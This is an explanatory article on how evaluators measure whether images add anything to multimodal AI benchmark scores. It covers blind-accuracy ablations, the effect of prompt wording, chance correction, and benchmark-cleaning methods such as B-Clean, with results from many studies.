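# Text instruction versus reference image in multimodal benchmarks: how to tell whether the image adds anything

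## What do the text and the image each contribute to a benchmark item?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. In a multimodal benchmark, each question, or item, combines text with another input, usually a picture but sometimes a video or sound recording. A model's score is the share of items it answers correctly. The score doesn't show whether a correct answer came from the picture, the wording of the question, or what the model had learned about the subject in training.

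The text instruction is all the words the model receives: the question, any description of what to look for, and the answer options. A reference image is a picture that shows the model what the task is about, such as which person to follow through a video.

### How a model takes in words and a picture

These benchmarks test vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such a model into three parts: a visual encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers, a language model that does most of the reasoning and writes the answer, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output.

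*Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes the typical design, in which the encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A small connecting network converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then receives a single sequence of tokens, the pieces of the picture followed by the pieces of the instruction. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, a patch is 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture of 1000 by 1000 pixels takes 36 patches each way, or 1,296 tokens, while a short question takes a few dozen.

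The language model can also run on the text alone, because a sequence with no image tokens is still a valid input. It has learned a great deal from text before anyone connects it to an image encoder, so it will often answer a question about a missing picture, and some of those answers will be right.

### Scores and chance

Multiple-choice tests are usually scored by accuracy, the percentage of items on which the model picked the right option. The chance level is the accuracy of random picking, which is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. Real benchmarks rarely match these values exactly. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) collects about 11,500 college-level questions with images from exams and textbooks. About 6% of them are open questions with no options, and random choice scores 23.9% on the test portion.

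Differences between scores are measured in percentage points. A rise from 60% to 80% is 20 points, but it is also a one-third increase in the number of right answers. Confusing the two can make a small effect look large.

### Three roles for an image

An image can supply information that the question needs and the text leaves out. If a map of the United States accompanies the question "What is the capital of Nebraska?", the map is unnecessary because the text already names the state. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) uses this example and proposes asking for the capital of the highlighted area instead. The text then specifies what kind of answer to give, and only the map shows which state is meant.

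An image can also identify the target of a question. *OmniCompass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a video benchmark built around this role. One of its questions is "When does the USA player wearing No. 33 complete the dunk?" The paired version asks "When does the player complete the dunk?" and adds a reference image showing which player. Both versions use the same video and have the same answer, a stretch of time in that video. Annotators had to choose images that identify the target without revealing the answer, and when they took an image from the video itself, they preferred a moment outside the one in question. The image is still unnecessary if only one player dunks in the clip, because "the player" is then enough.

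An image can also be redundant, meaning that the text already states its relevant content. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) made such items on purpose in *Compose and Fuse*. For example, the fact "Erin is friendly" appears as a sentence, a simple diagram and a spoken recording, and written rules lead from that fact to the answer. The diagram adds no information that the sentence lacks, but such an image can still raise or lower a model's score.

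The role depends on the wording as much as on the picture. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MathVerse*, showed this with school mathematics problems that come with diagrams. They sorted the text of each problem into three kinds of information:

- descriptions of what anyone can see in the diagram, such as which shapes it contains, which they called redundant
- properties that a careful viewer could work out from the diagram, such as two lines being parallel
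- measurements that the original diagram does not supply, such as an angle of 45 degrees

MathVerse presents each of its 2,612 problems in six versions. One pairs the full text with the diagram, and another gives the full text alone. The other four cut the text step by step, moving measurements and finally the question itself into the diagram. The diagram is nearly redundant in the first version and the only source of information in the last. To tell whether a benchmark's images add anything, one therefore has to check, item by item, what information the text leaves out.

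### Image contribution

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with four options each, and a model gets 80 right. The evaluators then run the same questions without the images, changing nothing else, and the model gets 60 right. An experiment that removes or replaces one part of the input is called an ablation, and the 60% is the model's blind accuracy. Image contribution is accuracy with the image minus blind accuracy on the same items, here 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points.

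Of the 80%, roughly 25 points are what random picking would have earned. The text instruction and the model's prior knowledge add 35, bringing the score to 60, and the image adds the remaining 20. A second model that also scores 80% with the images but falls to 25% without them gets 55 points from the image. The two models tie on a leaderboard, so a reader can't see this difference from their scores. A third model that scores 70% with the images and 25% without them would rank below both, although the image adds 45 points to its score, more than twice what it adds to the first model's.

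Real scores can be just as far apart. In the 2024 study that used the Nebraska question, the researchers ran GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, with and without images on several benchmarks. On MMMU it scored 53.6% with the images and 45.1% without, so the images added 8.5 points. On MMBench, a test of more general visual abilities, it scored 69.6% with the images and 17.6% without, a difference of 52 points. The researchers proposed a metric called multi-modal gain to measure this contribution.

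The definition requires the same items and the same model in both runs, so the test is a paired comparison in which only the input differs. Researchers commonly compare a vision-language model with a separate text-only model instead. In *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, a survey of models that lean on text, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn against drawing strong conclusions from that comparison, because adding a vision component also adds trainable parameters, which can improve performance even if the visual information is irrelevant to the task.

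Image contribution is also a net figure. The 20 points may come from 20 questions that the model answered correctly only with the image, or from 30 such questions minus 10 that it answered correctly only without the image. High blind accuracy doesn't show whether or how the model used the image when it had one.

### Background: from VQA to MMMU-Pro, 2015 to 2024

Some questions about an image can be answered without it, a problem known since the first large datasets of questions about pictures. For example, a model that has never seen the photograph can answer "What color is the banana?" with "yellow" and will usually be right. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) collected questions from online workers about more than 200,000 photographs, telling them to stump an imaginary smart robot and to ask only questions that need the image. Even so, people who saw the question without the photograph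 agreed with the reference answers 40.81% of the time, against 83.30% for people who saw both. On questions with free-form answers, the best model scored 57.75%, a version that had learned from questions alone scored 50.39%, and answering "yes" to everything scored 29.66%. Scores were therefore about 42 points higher with the photograph for people and about 7 points higher for models. The comparison is loose because people and models answered different portions of the test data, and the model without images was a separate one.

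Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a way to get the right answer without using the ability under test. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured how often this one worked. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "yes" for 87% of those that began "Do you see a". Part of the cause was that workers wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, and people rarely ask about a clock tower unless they can see one.

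Their remedy was VQA v2, the 2017 version of the dataset. For each question, workers looked through 24 similar photographs for one on which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that reads only the question cannot tell the two photographs apart, so it must get one wrong. The balance was imperfect because workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions (bananas, for example, are nearly always yellow), and in about 9% of cases the new answer was the same as the old one. A language-only model scored 48.21% on the old data and 43.01% on the new, while the best model that used the images went from 60.36% to 59.14%. The gap widened from about 12 points to about 16, which is some progress, but models could still answer many questions correctly without the image.

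VQA-CP followed in 2018 and kept the existing photographs and questions. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) redivided the data so that each type of question had different common answers in training and in testing. For "What color" questions, "white" was a frequent answer in training and "black" was the most frequent in testing. For sports questions, "tennis" was common in training and "skiing" in testing. The question-only model fell from 48.23% to 20.16%, and every model that used the image also fell, the best from 60.97% to 34.39%. Stacked attention networks had beaten neural module networks by about one point on the original data but trailed them by nearly three on the new split, so the shortcut had been affecting the ranking as well as the scores.

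VQA-CP only detects shortcuts that a model learned from the dataset's own training split. Most current vision-language models come with general training, and they can answer without the image because they know about the world and, in some cases, have already seen the test items. Benchmark designers therefore began filtering out questions that text-only models could answer.

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) removed questions from MMMU that text-only models could answer. It gave the questions without their images to four strong open text-only models, ten times each, and required an answer even when a model replied that it needed to see the picture. A model counted as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times, and the team dropped every question that at least three of the four could answer.

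Two of the questions show how text-only models could answer without the image. One asks which group most strongly supported the Grange, "represented by the standing figure in the cartoon". The Grange was an American farmers' organisation and the options include "Western farmers", so the cartoon isn't needed. Another asks for the five stages of a virus infection as labelled in a figure. The model wrote that it could not see the image, then correctly chose the option that lists the stages in the standard order.

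The team sampled 1,800 of the surviving questions, then raised the number of options from four to ten because the options still gave hints to text-only models. Reviewers removed another 70 questions during that step, which left 1,730. Random-choice accuracy fell from 24.9% to 12.8%; it stayed above 10% because some questions have fewer than ten options. However, the filter's results depended on the four models it used. It kept questions that two of them could answer, as well as questions that needed more knowledge than a text-only model had in 2024. Evaluators have therefore kept running newer models on MMMU-Pro without the images.

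Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, describe this history as a cat-and-mouse game and add that some benchmarks designed to block text-only answers have made it easier to answer from the image alone. The item-writing instructions for the later benchmark *C³PO* (2026), which combines text, pictures or video, and sound, tell writers to reject any question that someone could answer while ignoring one of the inputs, or from common sense without looking or listening. Writers make these checks by thinking through the question, before any model has tried it blind.

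## How is the image taken away, and does the method change the result?

Blind accuracy depends on what the model receives in place of the image. Evaluators use five main methods: they omit the image, send a blank one, send an unrelated one, shuffle the images among the benchmark's items, or blur only the relevant region. Each method keeps a different part of the input constant and produces an input that is rare in ordinary use.

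### The five methods

The simplest method is to omit the image and send the same words, so the language model receives no image tokens. The instruction may then make no sense, because it may still tell the model to look at a picture. The model can reply that it sees no picture, guess, or describe a picture it never received. The score therefore measures how readily the model answers without a picture, as well as what it can work out from the words and its general knowledge.

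A model's score without the image can reflect a default answer. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on 300 yes-or-no questions, half of which had "no" as the correct answer. LLaVA scored 94% with the images. Without them, it answered "no" every time and scored 50%. Qwen3-8B, a language model with no image encoder, did the same.

Sending a blank image keeps the format constant, so the model still receives image tokens and phrases such as "in the picture" still refer to something. The blank may be white, black, gray or random noise, and people seldom ask questions about pictures like these. The score measures how the model answers when its picture has no content, which isn't quite the same as answering from text alone. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a blank image and an everyday photograph shifted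 the refusal threshold by about the same amount, so a blank is not a neutral input.

Researchers can also leave out the image and fill its slots in the token sequence directly. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) tried all-zero vectors, random vectors, and the token for a space or line break repeated in every slot, along with all-white and all-black images. None of these matched the gains from the study's own method, which generates substitutes for the missing image's tokens.

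Removing the image hardly lowers scores on some questions. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) replaced the pictures with noise and asked models about ordinary scenes and scenes that defy common sense. The models still averaged about 95% on the ordinary scenes but did much worse on the strange ones. Since they had no picture in either case, the high score came from answering with whatever is usually true.

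An unrelated image is a real picture that has nothing to do with the question. The number of image tokens can stay the same. The picture and the question each look normal but don't match, and nothing in the input marks the picture as a mistake. The score measures how well the model answers from the text when it also has irrelevant and possibly conflicting evidence.

Shuffling is a version of this in which the unrelated picture comes from another item in the same benchmark. The full set of pictures and the full set of questions stay constant, and only the pairing changes. Madaan and colleagues, who shuffled 23 benchmarks, adapted the method from Perceptual Score, a 2021 technique by Gat, Schwartz and Schwing. They run each benchmark four times:

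- with the original pairs
- with each question next to a random image, to measure what the text contributes
- with each image next to a random question, to measure what the image contributes
- with both at random, as a baseline

They prefer shuffling to blanking because a blank picture or an empty question is unlike anything the model saw in training, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. If a score drops after blanking, the cause may be the lost information or the strange input. Shuffled inputs are all valid pictures and questions, so they attribute a drop after shuffling to the broken link between picture and question.

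The objection to shuffling is that a valid picture from another question can mislead the model. Suppose a question asks for the colour of a car and the shuffled picture shows a different car. A model that looks carefully will give the colour of the wrong car, and may score lower than it would from the text alone. The evaluator then subtracts a blind score that is too low and overstates the image's contribution. The risk is greatest when a benchmark's pictures resemble one another, as chest X-rays do. When the mismatch is obvious, a model may ignore the picture. In one of Madaan and colleagues' examples, models answered a question about the layers of the Earth even though it was paired with a diagram of a brain.

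Blurring only the region that contains the answer leaves the question and the rest of the picture unchanged, but someone first has to mark that region. A blurred patch looks less strange than a black square. The drop in accuracy measures how much the answers depend on detail in that region. If accuracy barely falls, the model may not have needed the picture, it may have inferred the answer from the rest of the picture, or the blur may have left enough detail visible.

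Hiding part of an image lowers accuracy much less than removing it. *Seeing without Looking* hid parts of images with black areas or noise rather than blur. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 94% to 91% with noise at a level of 0.5, to 88% with black at the same level, and to 78% with black at 0.75, compared with 50% with no image. At the 0.75 level, LLaVA was right on 95% of the questions whose answer was "no" but only 61% of those whose answer was "yes", so it was already shifting towards "no", its default answer without an image.

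### One task, three kinds of missing image

*Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2025) repeats its task with no image, an empty image and an unrelated image. The task tests words such as "mine" and "yours", whose meaning depends on who is speaking. Each picture shows a boy and a girl at a table with objects on it, and a green square marks one object. The model plays one of the children and chooses among four messages, which combine "I prefer" or "You prefer" with "mine" or "yours", so random guessing would score 25%.

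The prompt specifies which child is speaking, which child is looking at the marked object and who owns it. If the boy is speaking, the girl is looking, and the object belongs to the boy, the right message is "You prefer mine", which can be worked out without the picture. Although the image is redundant by design, the three blind conditions did not give similar results.

| Model | No image | Empty image | Unrelated image |
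|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 63.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-3 | 65.7% | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Ovis2-8B | 48.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 39.1% | 42.2% | 48.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 34.4% | 27.3% | 21.1% |
| Ovis2-4B | 2.3% | 7.0% | 31.2% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.0% | 14.1% | 7.0% |

GPT-4o scores highest of the seven models with no image but falls almost to chance with an unrelated one. Llama-4-Scout does better with an unrelated image than with none, and scores highest of the seven in that condition. If the evaluator measures the image's contribution by subtracting the unrelated-image score from the real-image score, instead of subtracting the no-image score, the contribution is 44 points larger for GPT-4o and 9 points smaller for Llama-4-Scout.

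There were only 128 trials, one per object. Llama-4-Scout's rise from 39.1% to 48.4% is a difference of 12 trials, some of which could be luck. GPT-4o's fall of 56 trials is too large to be luck. The unrelated picture must have interfered with an answer that GPT-4o could often find in the text, although these accuracies don't show whether it chose a wrong message or declined to choose.

A model that picks at random among four options gets about a quarter right, so a model that scores 0% is doing something systematic, such as refusing or writing a sentence that is not one of the options. A zero does not show that the text contains no usable information, because Ovis2-8B scored 48.4% on the same text once the empty picture was removed.

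Dong and colleagues also tried a much gentler removal, keeping the scene but putting a green square around every object so that the picture no longer showed which one mattered. Accuracy hardly changed, and for some models it rose slightly. Several models in the table fail badly once the whole scene is gone, so an evaluator who ran only the green-square test would wrongly conclude that the picture does almost nothing.

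### Blind runs of 20 models

The method sometimes depends on the model. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 20 models on 960 questions, 96 from each of ten benchmarks. Each question was cut down to two options, the right one and a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance was 50%. Every model then answered all the questions again without the images.

Twelve models accept text alone and received only the question and the options. The other eight need an image, so they received a uniform gray one of the original size. Six of the eight are dual encoders, which need an image because they turn it and the text into separate lists of numbers and choose the option whose numbers best match the image's.

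The 20 models scored between 57% and 94% with the images and between 49% and 60%, close to chance, without them. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fell from 93.5% to 55.2%, so the images added about 38 points. GPT-4.1 had the highest accuracy without images, 59.6%, down from 87.0% with them. The scores without images are probably near chance partly because each question has only two options, and a single random wrong answer leaves fewer clues than a full list of options.

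The text-only runs scored 51% to 60% and the gray-image runs 49% to 54%, but this doesn't show that gray images lower the score. No model did both, and most of the models that needed a gray image also scored lower with real pictures. One pair isn't a proper paired comparison, because the researchers no longer had access to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for its blind run and compared its earlier results with a blind run of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

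### Does the prompt admit that the image is missing?

An evaluator who omits the image can either tell the model or leave the prompt unchanged, and *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) showed that this choice affects the score. In what the paper calls mirage mode, the model gets the benchmark's usual prompt and question as if the image were there. In guess mode, the prompt adds that the image "has been removed for this question" and asks for a best guess and a reason.

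The name comes from the first case, where models often describe a picture that doesn't exist. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures but attached no pictures. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd in a missing photograph, Gemini 3 Pro answered that there were 98 people. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

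The researchers then compared GPT-5.1 in the two modes on three benchmarks: MicroVQA (questions about microscope images), MedXpertQA-MM (medical questions with clinical images) and MMMU-Pro. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three. Mirage mode scored higher in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, guess mode scored higher in five, and the modes tied in two.

Asadi and colleagues conclude that guess mode understates text leakage, the extent to which the text alone gives the answers away. They argue that a model told the picture is missing reasons cautiously from the visible text, while a model in mirage mode, which behaves as if it had the picture, also uses unnoticed patterns in the benchmark. Guessing is nevertheless a common way to clean a benchmark. MicroVQA's creators used it to find and remove questions with language shortcuts, yet GPT-5.1 still answered over 40% of the benchmark correctly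 in mirage mode.

Asadi and colleagues measured the drop, but the explanation for it is a hypothesis, which they call inferential. The experiment covers one model, and the added sentence both announces the missing image and asks for a written reason, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Their ordinary prompts also name the benchmark, and naming it raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on both medical benchmarks. Still, an evaluator who wants to know how well a model can do from the text alone should at least run mirage mode, because a guess-mode score can be well below what the same model achieves on the same words.

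*Seeing Is Solving*, by Croteau and Heffernan, found almost the opposite behaviour in school mathematics. It tested six models on 376 middle-school problems that need their figure, such as a graph or a labelled diagram. Each model tried each problem three times with the figure and three times without. Without the figure, the models refused in 95.4% to 98.9% of attempts, gave a wrong answer in at most 3.0% and gave a right one in at most 2.7%.

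The main reason for the contrast is probably the reply format. Croteau and Heffernan's models had to fill in a field stating whether the problem was solvable, so they could always decline. In *Mirage*, the prompts for multiple-choice benchmarks such as MicroVQA required the model to select exactly one answer. The problems also differed, because Croteau and Heffernan had kept only those that could not be solved from the text alone. They reviewed any problem that a model had solved without its figure and removed six from the set.

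When allowed to decline, Grok 4 declared 357 of its 1,128 attempts (32%) unsolvable even with the figures, and the scoring counts a refusal as wrong. The option to decline therefore lowers both the with-image and blind scores used to calculate the image's contribution, though it lowers the blind score far more.

Blind accuracy is the share of questions a model answers multiplied by its accuracy on those. OpenAI's o4-mini answered only 44 of its 1,128 blind attempts and got 30 of them right, so its accuracy was 68% on the questions it answered, but its blind accuracy was 2.7%. It may have answered mainly where it could infer the missing information, so the 68% might not hold for the rest. But the 2.7% mostly reflects how rarely it answered, so evaluators should report the refusal rate alongside blind accuracy.

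### Three measures, and a correction for chance

There are several ways to compare a model's accuracy on the same items with images (full) and without them (blind). Image contribution is full accuracy minus blind accuracy. The mirage score, which Asadi and colleagues computed for four models on six benchmarks, is blind accuracy as a percentage of full accuracy. A model that scores 60% blind and 80% with images has a mirage score of 75%.

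On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) correctly in mirage mode and scored 61.5% with the images. The image contribution is 61.5 − 43.8 = 17.7 percentage points. The mirage score is 43.8 / 61.5, or 71%, which could be read as meaning that nearly three quarters of the score came from the text.

But MicroVQA's questions have five options, so random guessing would score 20% in either run. Subtracting 20 points from both scores gives a ratio of 23.8 / 41.5, or about 57%. The image's contribution is still 17.7 points, because both scores drop by the same amount.

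Suppose GPT-5.1 can answer some share of the questions and picks at random among five options on the rest. To score 43.8% without the images, it must be able to answer about 30% of the questions, because guessing a fifth of the remaining 70% correctly adds another 14 points. To score 61.5% with the images, it must be able to answer about 52%. The images then raise the share it can answer by about 22 points, more than the 17.7-point rise in its score, because some of its correct answers without them were lucky guesses. Real guessing isn't perfectly random, as LLaVA's constant "no" shows, so the corrected figures are estimates.

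The correction matters most when there are few answer options. In HumanVQA, the dual encoder SigLIP scored 59.5% with the images and 49.4% with gray ones. Its mirage score is 83%, although its accuracy with gray images is no better than chance. After subtracting the 50% chance rate from both accuracies, the ratio is about zero. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a mirage score of 59% before the correction and 12% after it. A raw mirage score can therefore make a weak model look as if it depends heavily on text when it has learned little from either input. The corrected ratio is unstable for a model like SigLIP, because its denominator is less than ten points and a few lucky answers can change the ratio a lot.

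The third measure is calculated item by item, as the share of items that a model gets right with the real image and wrong with a black image of the same size. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses it to test whether reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards correct answers, improves a model's vision. In one of the three training recipes studied, the share rose from 38% for the original model to 47% after a first stage of training on worked examples, then fell to 42% after reinforcement learning. In another, it rose from 38% to 44% to 50%. Average benchmark accuracy rose at every stage, so a higher benchmark score did not reliably mean better vision. The comparison is loose, however, because the benchmark average came from mathematics and logic questions and the vision measure from general questions about pictures.

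This measure is never smaller than the image contribution computed from the same two runs, because image contribution also subtracts the items the model gets right only without the image.

Two accuracies are not enough to calculate the item-by-item measure. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on MicroVQA with the images and 43.8% without them. The share of questions it got right only with the image could be anything from 17.7%, if the images never turned a right answer into a wrong one, to 56.2%, if they corrected every wrong answer. An evaluator has to keep the answers to each question from both runs to find the actual value.

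Lucky guesses affect this measure as well. Suppose every question in a four-option benchmark needs its picture, and a model answers them all correctly with the pictures. Without the pictures, it still guesses a quarter of the answers correctly, and those questions drop out of the count, so the model would score 75%. With two options it would score 50%, so scores from benchmarks with different numbers of options are not comparable unless they are corrected for chance.

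## How much of a benchmark score survives without the image?

Without the images, current models still correctly answer about two thirds of the questions on one school-science benchmark and almost none on some others. These scores are hard to compare because random guessing scores 50% on yes-or-no questions, 20% on questions with five options and almost nothing when the model has to write its own answer. The scores also depend on which models are tested, since stronger models tend to know more.

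### Benchmarks on which much of the score survives

Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks in mirage mode, which omits the images without telling the model. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

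Answer formats explain part of that range. VQA-RAD, one of the three medical benchmarks, has 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep about two thirds of its score without using the text at all. The other two medical benchmarks, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, have five options per question. MMMU-Pro has up to ten, although Asadi and colleagues describe it as a four-option test.

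They also conclude that blind accuracy was larger than the gain from adding the images for every model and benchmark. This doesn't match their own counts in two cases. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly without the images (32.1%) and scored 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM it went from 37.9% to 77.8%, a gain of 39.9 points. It kept about half of its score on these two benchmarks and 55% on MMMU-Pro, so to average 70% over all six it would need to keep about 90% on the other three. The counts may come from a separate run. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the older model, kept between 71% and 75% on the same three benchmarks.

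Smaller models also do well from the text alone. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested five models from five companies, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the questions from 18 benchmarks without the images. Each model answered every question eight times. The models were right 66.7% of the time on AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about school-science diagrams, and 51.2% of the time on MMMU.

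*VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 2,548 multiple-choice questions in Vietnamese, drawn from national school exams, driving tests and IQ tests. Five proprietary models averaged 72.7% with the images and 51.5% without them, while random picking would earn 25.9%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.0% without the images. Yet only 185 questions (7.26%) were labelled as answerable from the text alone, based on judgments by OpenAI's o3 that people then checked.

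A question is labelled as needing its image if the text doesn't settle the answer, but a model that can rule out two of four options will still be right half the time. Dang and colleagues sorted the answers two models gave without images by how the model had reached them. Gemini 3 Pro relied on subject knowledge or on eliminating options in 78% of its answers, and 68% of those were right. Its output described the question as remembered in another 253 cases, but only 56 of those questions matched the original exam source exactly. Dropping the 56 changed the average score with images by 0.06 points, so memorised questions can't explain much of the score that remains without images.

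The table compares these blind scores with the scores expected from random guessing. The first three rows are averages over five models, and the last three give the range across GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models.

| Benchmark | Options | Random picking | Blind accuracy | Points above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | four | 25% | 66.7% | 42 |
| VMMU | mostly four | 25.9% | 51.5% | 26 |
| MMMU | mostly four | 23.9% | 51.2% | 27 |
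| MMMU-Pro | up to ten | 12.8% | 44.6–49.6% | 32–37 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | five | 20% | 37.9–49.2% | 18–29 |
| MicroVQA | five | 20% | 32.1–44.9% | 12–25 |

MMMU-Pro has a lower blind score than MMMU but sits further above random picking, though stronger models produced the MMMU-Pro figures.

A larger group, of 28 models, kept somewhat less of its accuracy without the images on *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a set of 1,116 science questions. Accuracy was 35.5% with the images and 21.0% without them, so about 59% of the score survived. Removing the images also shrank the gap between the best and worst model from 38.6 points to 18.5. The models mentioned the missing image in only 9.2% of the answers they gave without it.

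### A text-only model that beat the radiologists

The most extreme result comes from chest X-rays. ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 X-ray studies from four US health systems. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA's public training set, without the images. On a held-out test set, it beat all the frontier models, which had the X-rays, and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

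The model is unlikely to have memorised the test, because Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA and the held-out questions were private. It must have learned regularities in how the questions and options are written, perhaps including which findings tend to be right or wrong answers.

The text-only model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and the radiologists had not, so its win is not evidence that radiologists or frontier models read X-rays badly. But it does mean that a high ReXVQA score isn't good evidence that a model can read X-rays, especially if its developers trained it on the public questions.

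### Benchmarks on which little survives

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, found much lower scores without the image. They tested six open models, of up to about 11 billion parameters, on 540 images and their questions from 21 public benchmarks. The models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the images and 5% to 9% without them.

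AI2D is one of the 21 sources, so the subject matter alone can't explain the contrast with the 66.7% that Yuan and colleagues measured. One likely reason is that Singla and colleagues graded free-form answers, using another language model to judge whether each one matched the reference answer, so random guessing earned almost nothing. Another is that their models were smaller than most of those in the table above. Singla and colleagues conclude that nobody could answer these questions from the text, but they tested only six small models without the image and left out proprietary models because of the cost.

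They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four harder questions for each image. It wrote one of the four from the image alone, without an existing question to build on, and was told not to hint at what the image showed. These questions had the lowest blind scores, between 2% and 4%, but they were so hard that the image didn't help most models much. Five of the six models scored between 10% and 16% with the image, a contribution of 7 to 13 points, compared with 34 to 45 points for the same models on the original questions. Human reviewers also had to correct 42.8% of the reference answers. A low blind score therefore doesn't show that a question is a good test of vision, because questions that are too hard or have wrong reference answers also get low blind scores.

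Blind scores can also be low for the strongest models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, has 522 tasks with written answers that a judge grades against a list of criteria. The paper reports three runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on every task with the media removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once and only four all three times. One of the questions is whether a musician in an orchestra could touch the director without standing up. The blind model correctly answered no and added that the director was too far away.

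The repeated runs help separate luck from knowledge. A model guessing at random on a yes-or-no task would pass at least once in three attempts 7/8 of the time and pass all three 1/8 of the time. So if the model had only been guessing, about one in seven of the 67 tasks that passed at least once, or roughly ten, would have passed every time. Only four did, so there is no sign of a group of tasks that the model could reliably solve from the text alone.

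Benchmark designers have several ways to lower the blind score:

- They can remove the answer options. DatologyAI's team (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, did this to AI2D, and the average score of 27 open models with the images fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. That isn't a blind score, but it shows how much the options were helping.
- They can keep the options but rotate their order and give credit only if the model is right every time. With four options and four rotations, random picking succeeds once in 256 tries instead of once in four.
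- They can write questions about details that only this image could settle. In Yuan and colleagues' audit, 96% of the questions in ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, survived all the filters, compared with 15.7% for MMMU.

### B-Clean: dropping every question that a model answers blind

An evaluator who can't rewrite a benchmark can remove the questions that models answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues propose a strict version called B-Clean, which has four steps:

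1. Run every model that will take part in the comparison on the whole benchmark in mirage mode, and record which questions each one gets right.
2. Remove every question that at least one of the models got right.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, and also remove whatever that model answers correctly.
4. Run all the models on the remaining questions, with the images.

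The procedure was applied to three benchmarks and three models, without the optional step. It removed 802 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, 1,486 of MedXpertQA-MM's 2,000 and 1,302 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730, leaving about a quarter of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Blind | With images | With images, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
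| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

Asadi and colleagues take the changed rankings on two of the three benchmarks as a sign that answers from text had inflated the scores behind the original order. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. After cleaning, the two are 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM (about ten of 514 questions) and 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro (about five of 428), differences that could easily be chance. GPT-5.1's loss of its eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro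 is better evidence that the cleaning changed something.

### How much of the cut was luck?

B-Clean removes a question if any model gets it right once, even by luck. If the text of a five-option benchmark gave no clues, so that every question needed its image, and three models guessed independently at random, all three would be wrong on 0.8³ = 51.2% of the questions. B-Clean would remove the other 48.8%. On MicroVQA that would be about 509 questions, so luck alone can't account for the 802 that B-Clean removed.

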